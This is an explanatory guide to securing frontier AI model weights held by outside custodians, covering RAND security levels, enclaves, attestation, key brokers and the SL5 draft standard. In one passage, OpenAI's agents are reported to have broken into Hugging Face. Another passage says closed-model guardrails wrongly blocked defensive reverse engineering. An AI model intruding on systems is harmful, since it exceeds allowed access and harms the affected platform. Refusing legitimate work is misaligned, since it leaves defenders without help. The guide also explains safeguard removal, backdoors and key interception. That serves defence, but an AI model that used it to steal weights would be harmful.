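# Choosing and supervising outside custodians of frontier AI model weights

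## Who holds model weights besides the developer, and what can go wrong

A custodian of AI model weights is an organisation that stores or runs, on systems it controls, a model trained by another company, the developer. Cloud companies do this every day, and government laboratories do it less often. The choice of custodian matters most for frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability available at the time. Few laws mention such custodians by name, so anyone choosing or supervising one must take much of the guidance from computer security and from the law of torts, trusts, finance and licensing.

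### What weights are, and why nobody can call back a copy

Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, describes them as billions of parameters that represent the model's knowledge. They are stored in one or more files, and anyone with a usable copy and suitable hardware can run the model.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) puts the size of a frontier model's weights in the terabytes. It cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). These figures are dated, but they show how much a thief saves by skipping training. Besides the weights, the thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the arrangement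 of its parts), and RAND notes that the thief may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

Copying model weights leaves the original file in place, so the developer may not notice. Whoever has the copy can make more before the developer tries to recover it, and the developer cannot remotely shut down a model running on someone else's machine. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

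### Custody and access

Custody means holding the file of model weights, while access means sending requests to a model that runs on an operator's computers and getting back only the answers. The operator can screen, refuse and log those requests, and can close the user's account.

Once a developer hands over a usable copy of the weights, the new holder can run the model without the developer's filters, logs and bans, which remain on the developer's servers. The holder can also alter the model, for instance by removing its safety constraints, which specialists call "abliteration". Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights the developer has published, are "effectively meaningless". A custodian that can read the file has the same technical freedom as someone who downloaded an open model,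 and is restrained only by its contract and its own controls.

That freedom can be useful to defenders. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. When Hugging Face tried to investigate, the guardrails on advanced closed models such as Claude Opus wrongly classified its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, according to CBS News. The company used open-weight models instead, which attackers could also use to avoid such guardrails.

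Losing the weights is also different from misuse of a model whose weights never moved. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the AI developer Anthropic described a case of such misuse in the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Anthropic said that in September 2025 it had detected a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulating its Claude Code tool in an attempt to infiltrate roughly 30 targets, with a few successes. The group could use the model but did not hold its weights. Anthropic could detect the group because the model ran on Anthropic's systems, and it would have had no traffic to monitor if the group had run its own copy.

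The boundary is unclear in two cases. In model extraction and model distillation, both on RAND's list of attacks, an attacker uses a model's answers to reconstruct or imitate it without access to the weight file. In the other case, a custodian may hold an encrypted file that it cannot read, and confidential computing aims to keep the weights unreadable to the custodian even while the model runs.

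### The kinds of custodian

Cloud companies are the most familiar outside custodians of model weights. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reported that Claude was running on a million of Amazon's own chips at Project Rainier, a cluster spread across Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi. Anthropic used most of the chips to answer queries and some to train models in the evenings, pausing the training runs during the day, so Amazon's machines hold the weights of unfinished models as well as finished ones.

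The sums have grown since. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, another AI company, under terms running into 2029. Whether a supplier can read the weights on its machines depends on who controls the software and the encryption keys, not on how much the developer spends.

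A data-centre landlord supplies the building, the power and the locks, and may never log in to a computer. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for data centres in Texas, New York and elsewhere with the British company Fluidstack. Banker's *Anthropic ще инвестира 50 млрд. долара в нови AI центрове в САЩ* (2025), a Bulgarian news report, describes it as Anthropic's first large infrastructure project without cloud partners such as Amazon and Google. A landlord is a custodian in the strict sense only if it controls the systems that hold the weights, but it still deserves scrutiny because it decides who enters the building. RAND describes a breach at the retailer Target, where attackers broke into a heating and air-conditioning vendor and then used that vendor's network access to reach customer data. The case is an analogy from outside AI, but data centres also use many cooling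 contractors.

Evaluators test what a model can do or how it behaves, and auditors check a developer's claims about safety or security. Both can do much of their work by querying the model, and they become custodians only when they take a copy of the weights. For example, Los Alamos National Laboratory helped OpenAI assess its models' reasoning, and nothing in the laboratory's account suggests that it needed the weights. An auditor without a copy can still be a security risk. RAND points out that third-party auditors may have privileged access to a developer's internal network, which an attacker can use to launch the next step of an attack.

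Los Alamos National Laboratory later became a custodian as well, and it is the clearest government example. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* set out a plan to work with Microsoft to put one of OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory. Keating (2026) reports in the Vox story *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the o3 model. By August, o3 was running on Venado on a classified network, for researchers at three national laboratories (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Keating adds that the laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet. This keeps outsiders away from the weights, but it also keeps OpenAI from accessing its own model there,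 so OpenAI must rely on the laboratory to learn how people use it.

Public examples of backup and escrow agents for frontier weights are scarce. A backup agent keeps a spare copy in case the main one fails. An escrow agent keeps a copy and releases it only under conditions the parties agreed on beforehand. Both protect against losing the model but create another copy that could be stolen. RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data as one way to get around a security system.

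Platforms also host weights that their owners have not published, or have published only to approved users ("gated" weights). AWS's *Share a model for another account to use* explains that a customer's custom model on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models, is by default available only in the account and region where the customer created it. The owner can share the model with another account, which then copies it, so the owner has to worry about the security of both accounts. A single intrusion at a shared platform could also expose the files of many developers. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the July incident at Hugging Face as an attack on the platform's infrastructure, which illustrates this risk but is not evidence that hosted weights were lost.

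A developer should also check its own researchers' devices for weights before it counts outside holders. A speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, and expected developers to scale back this practice.

### The harms

The literature focuses mostly on theft, whether by outsiders or employees. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the threats named in Anthropic's prospectus include nation-states, insiders and applicants who seek jobs under a false identity. The insider threat is plausible. In October 2026, US authorities announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer charged with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for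 years*. The charge is unproven and concerns eavesdropping at a developer, not theft of weights from a custodian. But each custodian adds to the insider risk, because the developer did not hire its staff and cannot dismiss them.

Tampering means changing the weights. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* warns that altering them can degrade a model's performance or enable targeted attacks. The tampering may not be obvious, because the model may still answer most questions as before.

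A custodian can also misuse the model without moving or changing anything. It might run the model for a customer or purpose the developer never approved, or its staff might do so after hours. If the custodian keeps the only logs, the developer will probably not find out.

When the relationship ends, the developer wants the custodian to delete the weights, because a custodian can send them back and still keep a copy. But the developer cannot inspect every disk on which a copy might survive. A custodian that falsely claims to have deleted everything leaves the developer believing that no copies remain, whereas an open refusal at least reveals the dispute.

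Another risk is loss of availability, where the weights stay secret but the developer or its customers cannot use them. A fire, bankruptcy or commercial dispute could cause this. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic relies on cloud companies that also sell competing models, and that it warned investors those companies might favour their own products in pricing or in access to computing capacity.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

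Most discussion of custodians now uses terms from RAND's 2024 study. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including some from national security, the security industry and AI companies, and built its scale in four steps.

1. It defined five classes of attacker by their resources and skills, from amateurs to the most capable states.
2. It listed 38 attack vectors, meaning ways to get at the weights, in nine categories: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining access controls, bypassing the main security system, AI-specific attacks, reaching protected data or networks, physical intrusion, supply-chain attacks and human intelligence. The vast majority had already occurred in the real world.
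3. With the experts it scored, from 1 to 5, how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker.
4. It defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class, and assigned protective measures to the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly carry out the attack in question. Further rounds with the experts adjusted the result.

The levels are cumulative, so an SL3 system also needs everything in SL1 and SL2.

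| Level | What the system can withstand | Typical attackers | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | None specified |
| SL2 | Most professional but opportunistic efforts | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs | None specified |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Two |
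| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Four |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the very best of those institutions | The most capable states, on their few most important targets | Eight |

RAND says systems at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop their attackers, but that one could only "plausibly" claim this for SL5, the highest level. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach and thought a developer would probably need help from the national security community to achieve it.

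In its press summary, RAND (2024) illustrated the gap between attacker classes with one attack, finding and exploiting an existing vulnerability in a model's machine-learning software. An amateur might have a less than 20 per cent chance of success, while a top state would have a chance of more than 80 per cent. These figures are rounded expert judgements, not measured frequencies. They assume that the victim is an average technology company with SL1 protection, and they count an attack as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker does not obtain them. Each figure also covers only a single operation. If an amateur's chance were 10 per cent and ten amateurs tried independently, at least one would succeed about 65 per cent of the time.

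The study's most useful points for custody may be that strength against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another, and that defending one system well does not protect the weights if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. RAND considers it critical, even at SL2, to centralise all copies on a limited number of controlled and monitored systems. Every new custodian makes this harder. The benchmarks for suppliers become stricter as the levels rise, from a review of their security at SL2 to security on a par with the organisation's own at SL3.

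The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. A custodian's claim to meet SL4 or SL5 therefore deserves more scrutiny than a claim to meet SL2.

RAND wrote its popular SL scale to help developers protect their own weights, although one of the five settings it considered was a separate organisation running the model on its own premises. The scale covers theft, copying and mimicry of weights, but not tampering, availability or the misuse of legitimate access. A custodian could fully meet SL4 and still refuse to delete the weights. The benchmarks are not law; RAND offers them as guidance and says nobody should treat them as a compliance regime.

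Other publications have still built on the RAND study. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, takes its central term from the study and turns the study's top level into requirements for AI data centres. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapts the framework to research know-how, with 44 attack vectors and its own five levels. Weights are easier for a developer to guard than know-how because they form a single digital artifact, while know-how is scattered across code, documents and people's heads. Being a single artifact also means that a developer can give the weights away whole.

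### The order of the work

A developer, or a regulator overseeing it, first decides whether the weights should leave the developer at all, and in what form. It then sets a security standard for custodians, checks the candidates against it, and chooses among them within its legal duties, taking particular care with auditors and evaluators. Next it writes the contract and supervises the custodian. If the custodian or the developer later changes owners, the developer or regulator must decide whether the arrangement can continue.

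## Deciding whether the weights should leave, and in what form

The developer first has to decide whether an outside organisation needs the weights at all, because the answer determines how much it must trust the custodian. A company that can only query a model can do far less damage than one with a readable copy. The developer can keep the weights and answer queries, let outsiders work on the developer's premises or machines, give a custodian an encrypted copy while controlling the keys, or give the custodian a readable copy.

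| Arrangement | What the outsider can see | What the outsider can do | What the developer must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps the weights and answers queries | The model's answers | Use the model within the developer's filters; try to imitate it from its answers | Its own filters and monitoring |
| Outsiders work on the developer's premises or machines | Whatever the developer opens to them, possibly the weights | Study or alter the model on monitored machines; try to take a copy out | The visitors, and its own controls on what leaves |
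| Custodian holds encrypted weights and the developer controls the keys | An encrypted file and the activity around it | Run the approved software; switch it off; attack the hardware | The chip maker, the approved software, whoever releases the keys, and the physical security of the machines |
| Custodian holds a readable copy | Everything | Run, copy, alter or leak the model | The custodian, its staff and its subcustodians |

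A developer should stop at the first row that lets the outsider do its job. A bank that wants a model to summarise documents, for example, needs only the model's answers. But a developer that offers only query access may still have an outside custodian. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's chips, so a cloud company already has custody of the weights. Withholding them from customers only avoids adding another custodian.

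### Keeping the weights with the developer

Query access is the safest option for the weights, but the outsider gives up some privacy because the developer receives every prompt in plain text. This matters to evaluators because a private set of test questions loses its value once it leaks into a model's training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leaks for roughly half of the 31 models studied. A promise not to log the questions helps only if the evaluator trusts the developer to keep it.

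Businesses have a similar worry about their data. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies in regulated industries often want assurance that the AI provider's staff cannot see what they send. Much of the pressure to move weights therefore comes from outsiders who want to protect their own secrets and have no particular interest in the weights.

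For some tests, an evaluator may want to see the model's internal values as it runs as well as its answers, or to change those values and see what happens. Outside evaluators who work on the developer's machines can do this without taking a copy of the weights, and the developer keeps the logs and can end the session. The developer still has to trust the evaluators and limit what they can reach on its computer network.

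The visitors have to trust the developer too. Trask and colleagues point out that whoever runs a computer can in principle watch everything on it, and can also run a different program from the one requested. An evaluator using the developer's machines therefore cannot be certain that it tested the model the developer sells. In practice, few outsiders get direct access to the weights. That access tends to go to evaluators with close ties to a developer, such as those working as its employees.

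### Why encrypting the file is not enough

Encrypting the weights before sending them to a custodian protects them in transit and on disk, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt them before it can use them. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that the calculations inside a model require full access to the weights, inputs and outputs. According to Corvex (2026), which sells a product to protect weights, a standard cloud machine decrypts the weights in its processor and passes them unencrypted to the graphics chip's memory, where the host's software can inspect them.

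Developers should therefore ask which stage a provider's encryption covers. CoreWeave, a cloud company specialising in AI, announced in October 2026 that customers could use their own keys for stored data. It was still planning protection for data in use, starting with selected machines. If a developer relied on the storage keys alone, its weights would still be readable in the memory of CoreWeave's machines whenever the model ran.

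Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The processor sets aside an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, and encrypts its memory with keys that the host's operating system never holds. NVIDIA has extended this protection to its graphics chips (GPUs), which perform most of a model's computation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the hardware also encrypts data sent between the processor and the GPU, and between GPUs.

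An enclave can also prove what software it is running. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The chip uses this key to sign a report of the software in the enclave. The signed report is called an attestation, and anyone can use certificates published by the manufacturer to check that a genuine chip signed it.

### How the key reaches the right machine

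The developer can use attestation to decide which machines receive the key that decrypts the weights. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the process, outlined below.

1. The developer builds and signs the software that will run the model, encrypts the weights, and writes a policy listing the software, hardware and settings it will accept.
2. The custodian configures its machines and starts that software inside an enclave.
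3. A verifier sends the enclave a challenge, which is a random number that it uses only once (a "nonce").
4. The enclave collects signed reports from the processor and the GPU, along with measurements of its software. A measurement is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The reports incorporate the challenge, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
5. The verifier checks that the signatures lead back to the manufacturer's certificates, that nobody has revoked those certificates, and that the measurements match the developer's list. It rejects stale reports, unexpected firmware and machines with security features turned off.
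6. A key broker, the service that gives out keys, confirms who is asking and what the verifier found. If everything matches, it sends the decryption key over a secure channel that only that enclave can read.
7. The enclave decrypts the weights in its protected memory and starts answering requests.

Whether the developer really controls the keys depends on who runs the key broker. NVIDIA's process stores the keys in an on-premises key-management system. If the premises belong to the custodian and its staff administer the system, the developer has only nominal control. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats the design does not cover. A developer that wants real control should run the broker itself or appoint someone the custodian cannot instruct. Either arrangement also makes it easier to replace the keys if the custodian changes owners.

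If the developer controls the broker, it can cut the custodian off by refusing the next request for a key. An enclave that is already running keeps its key until it shuts down, unless the developer's software must periodically ask for approval again.

Attestation also makes maintenance harder. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* warns that a change to the relevant software can alter the evidence and therefore whether the key is released. A routine update could lock the custodian out until the developer approves the new version. Approving a wide range of versions in advance would make lockouts less likely, but it would also let an attacker choose a version with a known flaw. The same guidance tells developers to disable interactive administrator access and to approve any emergency access separately.

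Speed is no longer a strong objection. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts the slowdown at under 7 per cent for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion. Frontier models are far larger and run across many chips, so these figures are only a guide. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing costs.

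Adoption of confidential computing is still at an early stage. According to Gekker and colleagues, Microsoft and OpenAI are working to bring it to live services on Azure, and Amazon and Anthropic are doing the same on AWS. They add that Google DeepMind's voluntary safety framework specifies it for the highest-risk models. But they describe the gap between demonstrations and production as substantial. Chip makers have no common attestation standard, and security staff may not know how to handle an incident when they cannot look inside the enclave.

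### What an enclave leaves exposed

NVIDIA says its design should stop a host administrator from reading the enclave's memory and a thief from taking unencrypted weights off a disk. The design does not protect against flaws in the developer's own software inside the enclave, or against side channels, which leak information through signals such as timing and power use. It also does not guarantee availability, because the custodian can still switch the machine off or block its network connection.

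NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks, which may be the most serious gap for custody because the custodian controls the building. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company and a chip maker would have to collude to break an enclave's guarantees, and that a cloud company could not recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory. This looks too confident, because Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes physical attacks on confidential computing chips as real and documented. Corvex's claim that protection is now "a certainty" is even harder to accept, because its product uses NVIDIA's confidential computing and NVIDIA makes no such promise.

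A developer that sends only encrypted weights can therefore worry less about the custodian's system administrators, but it should worry as much about who can physically open the machines as it would with unencrypted weights.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing vendor, released a proposed standard for these arrangements called the Weight Custody Manifest. It is available as a preview for software developers and has no legal force. OPAQUE designed it for AI developers whose customers insist on running a model on infrastructure the customers control, including "sovereign" clouds inside a country's borders. Imran Siddique, an OPAQUE executive, says it "protects the model from the customer".

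The developer signs a set of conditions, and the weights stay encrypted until a machine proves that it meets them. The developer can withdraw access later if the conditions change. The exchange with the key broker follows much the same steps as NVIDIA's. The hardware's evidence includes a transport key for that launch, and the broker seals the decryption key so that only the launched program can open it.

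Without the transport key, a dishonest custodian could forward a genuine enclave's report to the broker and intercept the decryption key on its way back.

The manifest requires evidence from the GPU only if the developer's conditions require it. Developers should normally require it, because the weights are in GPU memory for most of the time they are in use.

OPAQUE also published a test suite of 91 checks in four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. All 91 pass, but this provides limited assurance because the suite tests the protocol's logic with synthetic certificates instead of evidence from real chips, and skips the cryptographic verification of GPUs entirely. The public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program in a single ordinary Python process with a placeholder key, so no hardware separates the two.

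OPAQUE says that it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers hosted by Azure and Google Cloud, and that two independent builds of its software kit gave identical output across 5,948 files. No one outside the company seems to have assessed these results yet. A developer that wants to use the manifest should test it on the machines the custodian will use, as Help Net Security advises.

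Testing will not remove one weakness, which is that a valid signature cannot prove that only the chip still holds its signing key. An attacker who extracted the signing key from one genuine chip could imitate a protected machine, obtain the decryption key and open the weights on an ordinary computer. The broker's records would show a successful check, and the manufacturer could revoke the chip's certificate only after somebody noticed the problem.

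### Double-blind evaluation

The same technology can let an evaluator test a model without either side showing the other its secrets. Trask and colleagues propose that the developer and the evaluator share one enclave. Each checks the enclave's attestation, uploads its material (the developer's weights or the evaluator's test questions), and approves the code that will run. The enclave then runs the test, releases the results to the agreed recipients, and shuts down.

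The code may be secret too, and neither side wants to approve a program it cannot read. Trask and colleagues propose letting each party black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. None of these functions can send data out of the enclave, so the other party can accept the code without seeing all of it.

They tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google DeepMind model, on a Google Cloud machine with one NVIDIA H100 GPU and an Intel processor using TDX, Intel's memory-protection system. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model with questions from a part of the AILuminate safety benchmark that had never been given to any model. The questions covered hazards such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private questions.

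Trask and colleagues report that both evaluations worked, though they publish no scores for the model. The evaluations were an advance on a 2024 trial, which used the much older GPT-2 model and five rows of data.

However, the parties could not inspect everything. Google's software for running Gemini contained proprietary functions that the team could not replace in the time available, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not read all of the code or check all of it against the approved list. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

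The trial is weak evidence about outside custodians because Google supplied both the model and the cloud. Google's weights stayed on Google's machines, so only the evaluators had to trust someone else's hardware. A harder test would put one company's weights on another company's machines, have a third party check the attestation, and use a larger model. Trask and colleagues name clusters of many machines as their next step, since frontier models no longer fit on a single GPU.

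### A dedicated device for weights

Gekker and colleagues propose going further than an enclave with a "secure weight module", a device that would store the weights and run the model inside a tamper-resistant casing. An enclave depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them could expose the weights. The module would have no operating system or drivers. It would accept inputs and return outputs but would have no command for reading out the weights. Fixed pathways would connect the weight store to the rest of the chip, and a separate monitor would raise an alarm if the chip did anything unexpected.

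Hardware security modules already do something similar for encryption keys, but they contain fairly simple chips, whereas a weight module would need to house something close to a full GPU. Firms working on tamper resistance estimate that protection against leading states will take 18 months to four years to develop. Gekker and colleagues think the complete module is probably several years from production, so developers cannot yet require custodians to use one.

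Even a perfect module would have to return answers, and an attacker could train an imitation of the model on them. Gekker and colleagues suggest making outputs less detailed, adding noise and watching for suspicious query patterns, but they consider the problem unsolved for many uses. The experts they consulted ranked confidential computing fourth and the module eighth in importance among AI security priorities. Three of the agenda's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI developers, although the conflicts of interest they disclose mainly concern auditing, testing and standards.

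### Handing over a readable copy

Some custodians will still ask for weights they can read. Their hardware may lack a confidential mode, or their researchers may need to retrain the model in ways the developer cannot approve in advance. A disconnected network, such as the classified one at Los Alamos, could not reach a key broker at the developer's offices, so the broker would have to run inside it.

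The custodian can then remove the model's safeguards. According to Gekker and colleagues, this takes relatively few training examples and leaves the model's abilities intact.

A readable copy is also easier to tamper with. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes an experiment in which Pillar Security and Fujitsu's European research arm planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02 per cent of a model's parameters. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. Microsoft and NVIDIA caution in a joint paper on open-weight models that testing cannot establish that a file is the original, because tests show only how the model behaves. They recommend cryptographic signatures, which let a recipient check a file against the one the developer released.

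A developer should sign the weights before they leave, but if the custodian does the checking, it could show an inspector the untouched original while its service runs an altered copy. Attestation can help if the approved software checks the weights as it loads them. A signature also doesn't protect against copying, since a stolen copy carries the same valid signature.

### How far a limit on outbound data helps

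Any organisation that holds a readable copy of the weights can slow a theft by limiting how fast data can leave its network. For example, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. If only 10 gigabytes can leave each day, sending out a full copy takes 100 days, during which someone may notice the theft.

Such a limit need not interfere with a text service. If a token takes about four bytes, 10 gigabytes a day allows about 2.5 billion tokens of answers. Busier services, and those that produce images or video, would need a higher limit, which would also let a thief take out more of the weights each day.

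A thief could easily shorten the 100 days. Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter, with some loss of quality, would reduce the time to 50 days. If the limit applied to each machine separately, a thief with access to 20 machines could finish in five days. Someone could also avoid the network by carrying the weights out on a drive, much as OpenAI's representative carried the o3 weights into Los Alamos in briefcases.

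An insider who can change the limit is just as dangerous. Raising it to 1 terabyte would reduce the 100 days to one. People who can access the weights should therefore not be able to change the limit, and any change should alert the developer immediately.

A limit protects encrypted weights even less if the thief already has the encrypted file. The thief then needs only the decryption key, and a 256-bit key is 32 bytes long.

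## Setting the security standard a custodian must meet

A developer that decides to hand over weights, whether encrypted or readable, must next tell candidate custodians how well to protect them. A good standard specifies the attackers the custodian must be able to stop, then lists the controls it must have and the evidence it must show. A control is a specific safeguard, such as requiring two people to approve every copy. Asking for "industry-standard security" is not enough, because a custodian could honestly claim to provide it and still lose the weights to a competent criminal group.

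Most of the published standards are voluntary, and some are still drafts. A developer can make them binding by writing them into the custodian's contract. These terms add to any security duties that statutes impose.

### From the model's abilities to a security level

The developer should first consider what a thief could do with the model once its safeguards are gone, and who would want those abilities badly enough to steal the model. It can then pick the RAND security level meant to stop those attackers. A model's refusal to help with cyberattacks doesn't justify a lower level, because a thief could remove that safeguard.

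| What a thief could do with the model | Who would try hardest to get it | Sensible minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Little that published models do not already allow | Individual hackers and opportunists | SL2 |
| Commit fraud or break into ordinary companies more cheaply | Criminal groups; bribed or disgruntled staff | SL3 |
| Break into well-defended networks, or get serious help with weapons | Intelligence agencies | SL4 |
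| Automate most AI research | Leading states, as a top priority | SL5 |

The last row follows *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose primary use cases include an AI developer approaching fully automated research. The other rows are illustrative, and a developer could reasonably choose different cutoffs.

The cost of training a model is a poor guide to how hard someone will try to steal it. The SL5 draft assumes that a state might spend up to $1 billion on an operation, about five times the estimated cost of training Gemini Ultra. A state might spend more than training would cost because it lacks the chips or expertise to train the model itself, or because it wants to stop a rival from using it.

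Developers should set a security level for each model, and a custodian approved to hold one model should not be automatically approved to hold the next. If a developer approves a cloud company to hold an SL2 model and later wants to send it a model that can break into banks, the developer needs to check the company again. The developer should also consider what else the custodian holds, because a company with weights from four developers is a more attractive target than a company with weights from one, even if each model would justify only SL3 on its own.

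Because RAND's levels cover theft, the developer must set separate requirements for tampering, misuse, availability and deletion.

### RAND's standard for SL3

RAND's 2024 study described each level in broad terms. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) is much more detailed, with 262 controls meant to protect weights against organised cybercriminals and insiders. These address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

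RAND designed the controls so that an organisation could introduce them step by step within six to twelve months. It published the standard on August 25, 2026, so nobody has yet had time to test that estimate. A developer should still plan around it, because a custodian that starts work only after signing the contract may need a year to get ready. The developer should keep the weights until the custodian is ready.

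Building on SP 800-53 should make the standard easier to adopt. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), notes that procurement rules already require US federal contractors to implement the catalogue. A cloud company that sells to the government can therefore compare its existing controls with RAND's list to see what is missing.

Two companies can implement the same SP 800-53 control very differently, because NIST leaves blanks for each organisation to fill in. For example, one control requires two people to authorise certain actions, but the organisation decides which actions. A custodian could require two people to change a firewall but let one person copy the weights. In its draft, the SL5 Task Force tells organisations to focus the control on operations involving the most sensitive models and the keys that protect them. A developer should fill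 in the important blanks itself rather than accept a bare statement that the custodian "implements" a control.

Custodians also use contractors. One control in SP 800-53 requires a main contractor to pass its security obligations on to its subcontractors, and another requires reviews of suppliers, including whether foreign interests own or influence them. If an SL3 custodian sends its backups to an SL2 storage company, the weights have only SL2 protection, so the developer should require SL3 from every subcontractor that holds the weights, in line with RAND's 2024 benchmark.

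### The draft standard for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a version 0.1 draft by the SL5 Task Force, a project of the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology. The task force's technical group of about 100 people includes government specialists, security engineers from frontier AI developers and people from data-centre companies. The draft contains 43 controls in ten families, far fewer than RAND's 262 for a lower security level, because the task force started with work that takes years, such as constructing buildings and designing chips. A custodian would also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, including those for US government systems.

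The task force wants to stop state operations comparable to one in which 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge work for years, using access their state has developed over decades. It counts research, software and the model's inputs and outputs as critical assets alongside the weights, and it wants to prevent sabotage and loss of availability as well as theft.

The whole SL5 network is air-gapped, with no connection to outside networks. It contains "weight enclaves", groups of isolated machines that can access the weights directly. These are not the hardware enclaves of confidential computing. Each weight enclave must be at a single site, and no network may directly connect two of them. Only tested and signed code can run in a weight enclave, and nobody can write and run code there interactively. AI models that carry out research run their experiments elsewhere on the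 SL5 network.

Hardware at the edge of each weight enclave limits how much data can leave, even if nobody notices a theft. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives. The limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and the task force calls for other controls where they aren't. Sending only the model's final answers, without its intermediate reasoning, can save capacity.

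This design does not suit a cloud company that serves a model to the public, because the draft prohibits external connections and publicly accessible systems on the SL5 network. A developer that wants SL5 protection would have to keep a second, less secure copy of the same model to sell access to it online. The task force expects the economic value of the most advanced models to come increasingly from developers' internal research.

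The rules for buildings draw on US standards for facilities that handle intelligence secrets. Machines with access to protected information must be in "red zones", which have no wireless devices and normally no windows. Interlocking doors stop intruders from following an employee inside. The racks that hold the most sensitive models also need shielding, because an attacker can extract information from the radio waves that computers emit. The specified shielding reduces a signal's power by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion.

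Only staff with the highest of five internal clearance levels may enter a red zone without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. A cooling engineer or a repair technician from a chip maker would need an escort throughout the visit. This would be a big change for a custodian that relies on contractors to keep its machines running.

Chips may take the longest to secure. The draft requires accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) to isolate their own memory and resist physical attack. The task force notes that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on the main processor for memory isolation. Chip makers have to include these features before they finalise a design, so a custodian that waits until the chips are on sale will ask for the features too late.

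The task force hopes to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. It does not yet know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. It is also unsure whether encryption can protect long-distance links against the most capable states, even though the draft requires two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between sites. And it has not set a number for the limit on outbound data, which would depend on the size of the model and the expected attackers.

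Under the draft, the organisation's own chief security officer or site security manager approves the buildings, but the task force asks whether private self-certification provides meaningful assurance. With an outside custodian, the person who signs the approval works for the company that wants the contract. The developer should therefore inspect the site itself or choose the inspector.

### Protecting each place the weights lie

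A security level is only useful if the developer applies it everywhere someone could reach the weights. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), NIST's draft Special Publication 800-239, helps identify these places by dividing the computers in an AI data centre into four zones: computing, data storage, access and management.

Weights are in the storage zone when the model is idle and in the computing zone's memory when it runs. They could leave through the access zone, which connects the data centre to the outside world. Administrators use the management zone to control the machines that hold the weights, though the zone itself may hold none.

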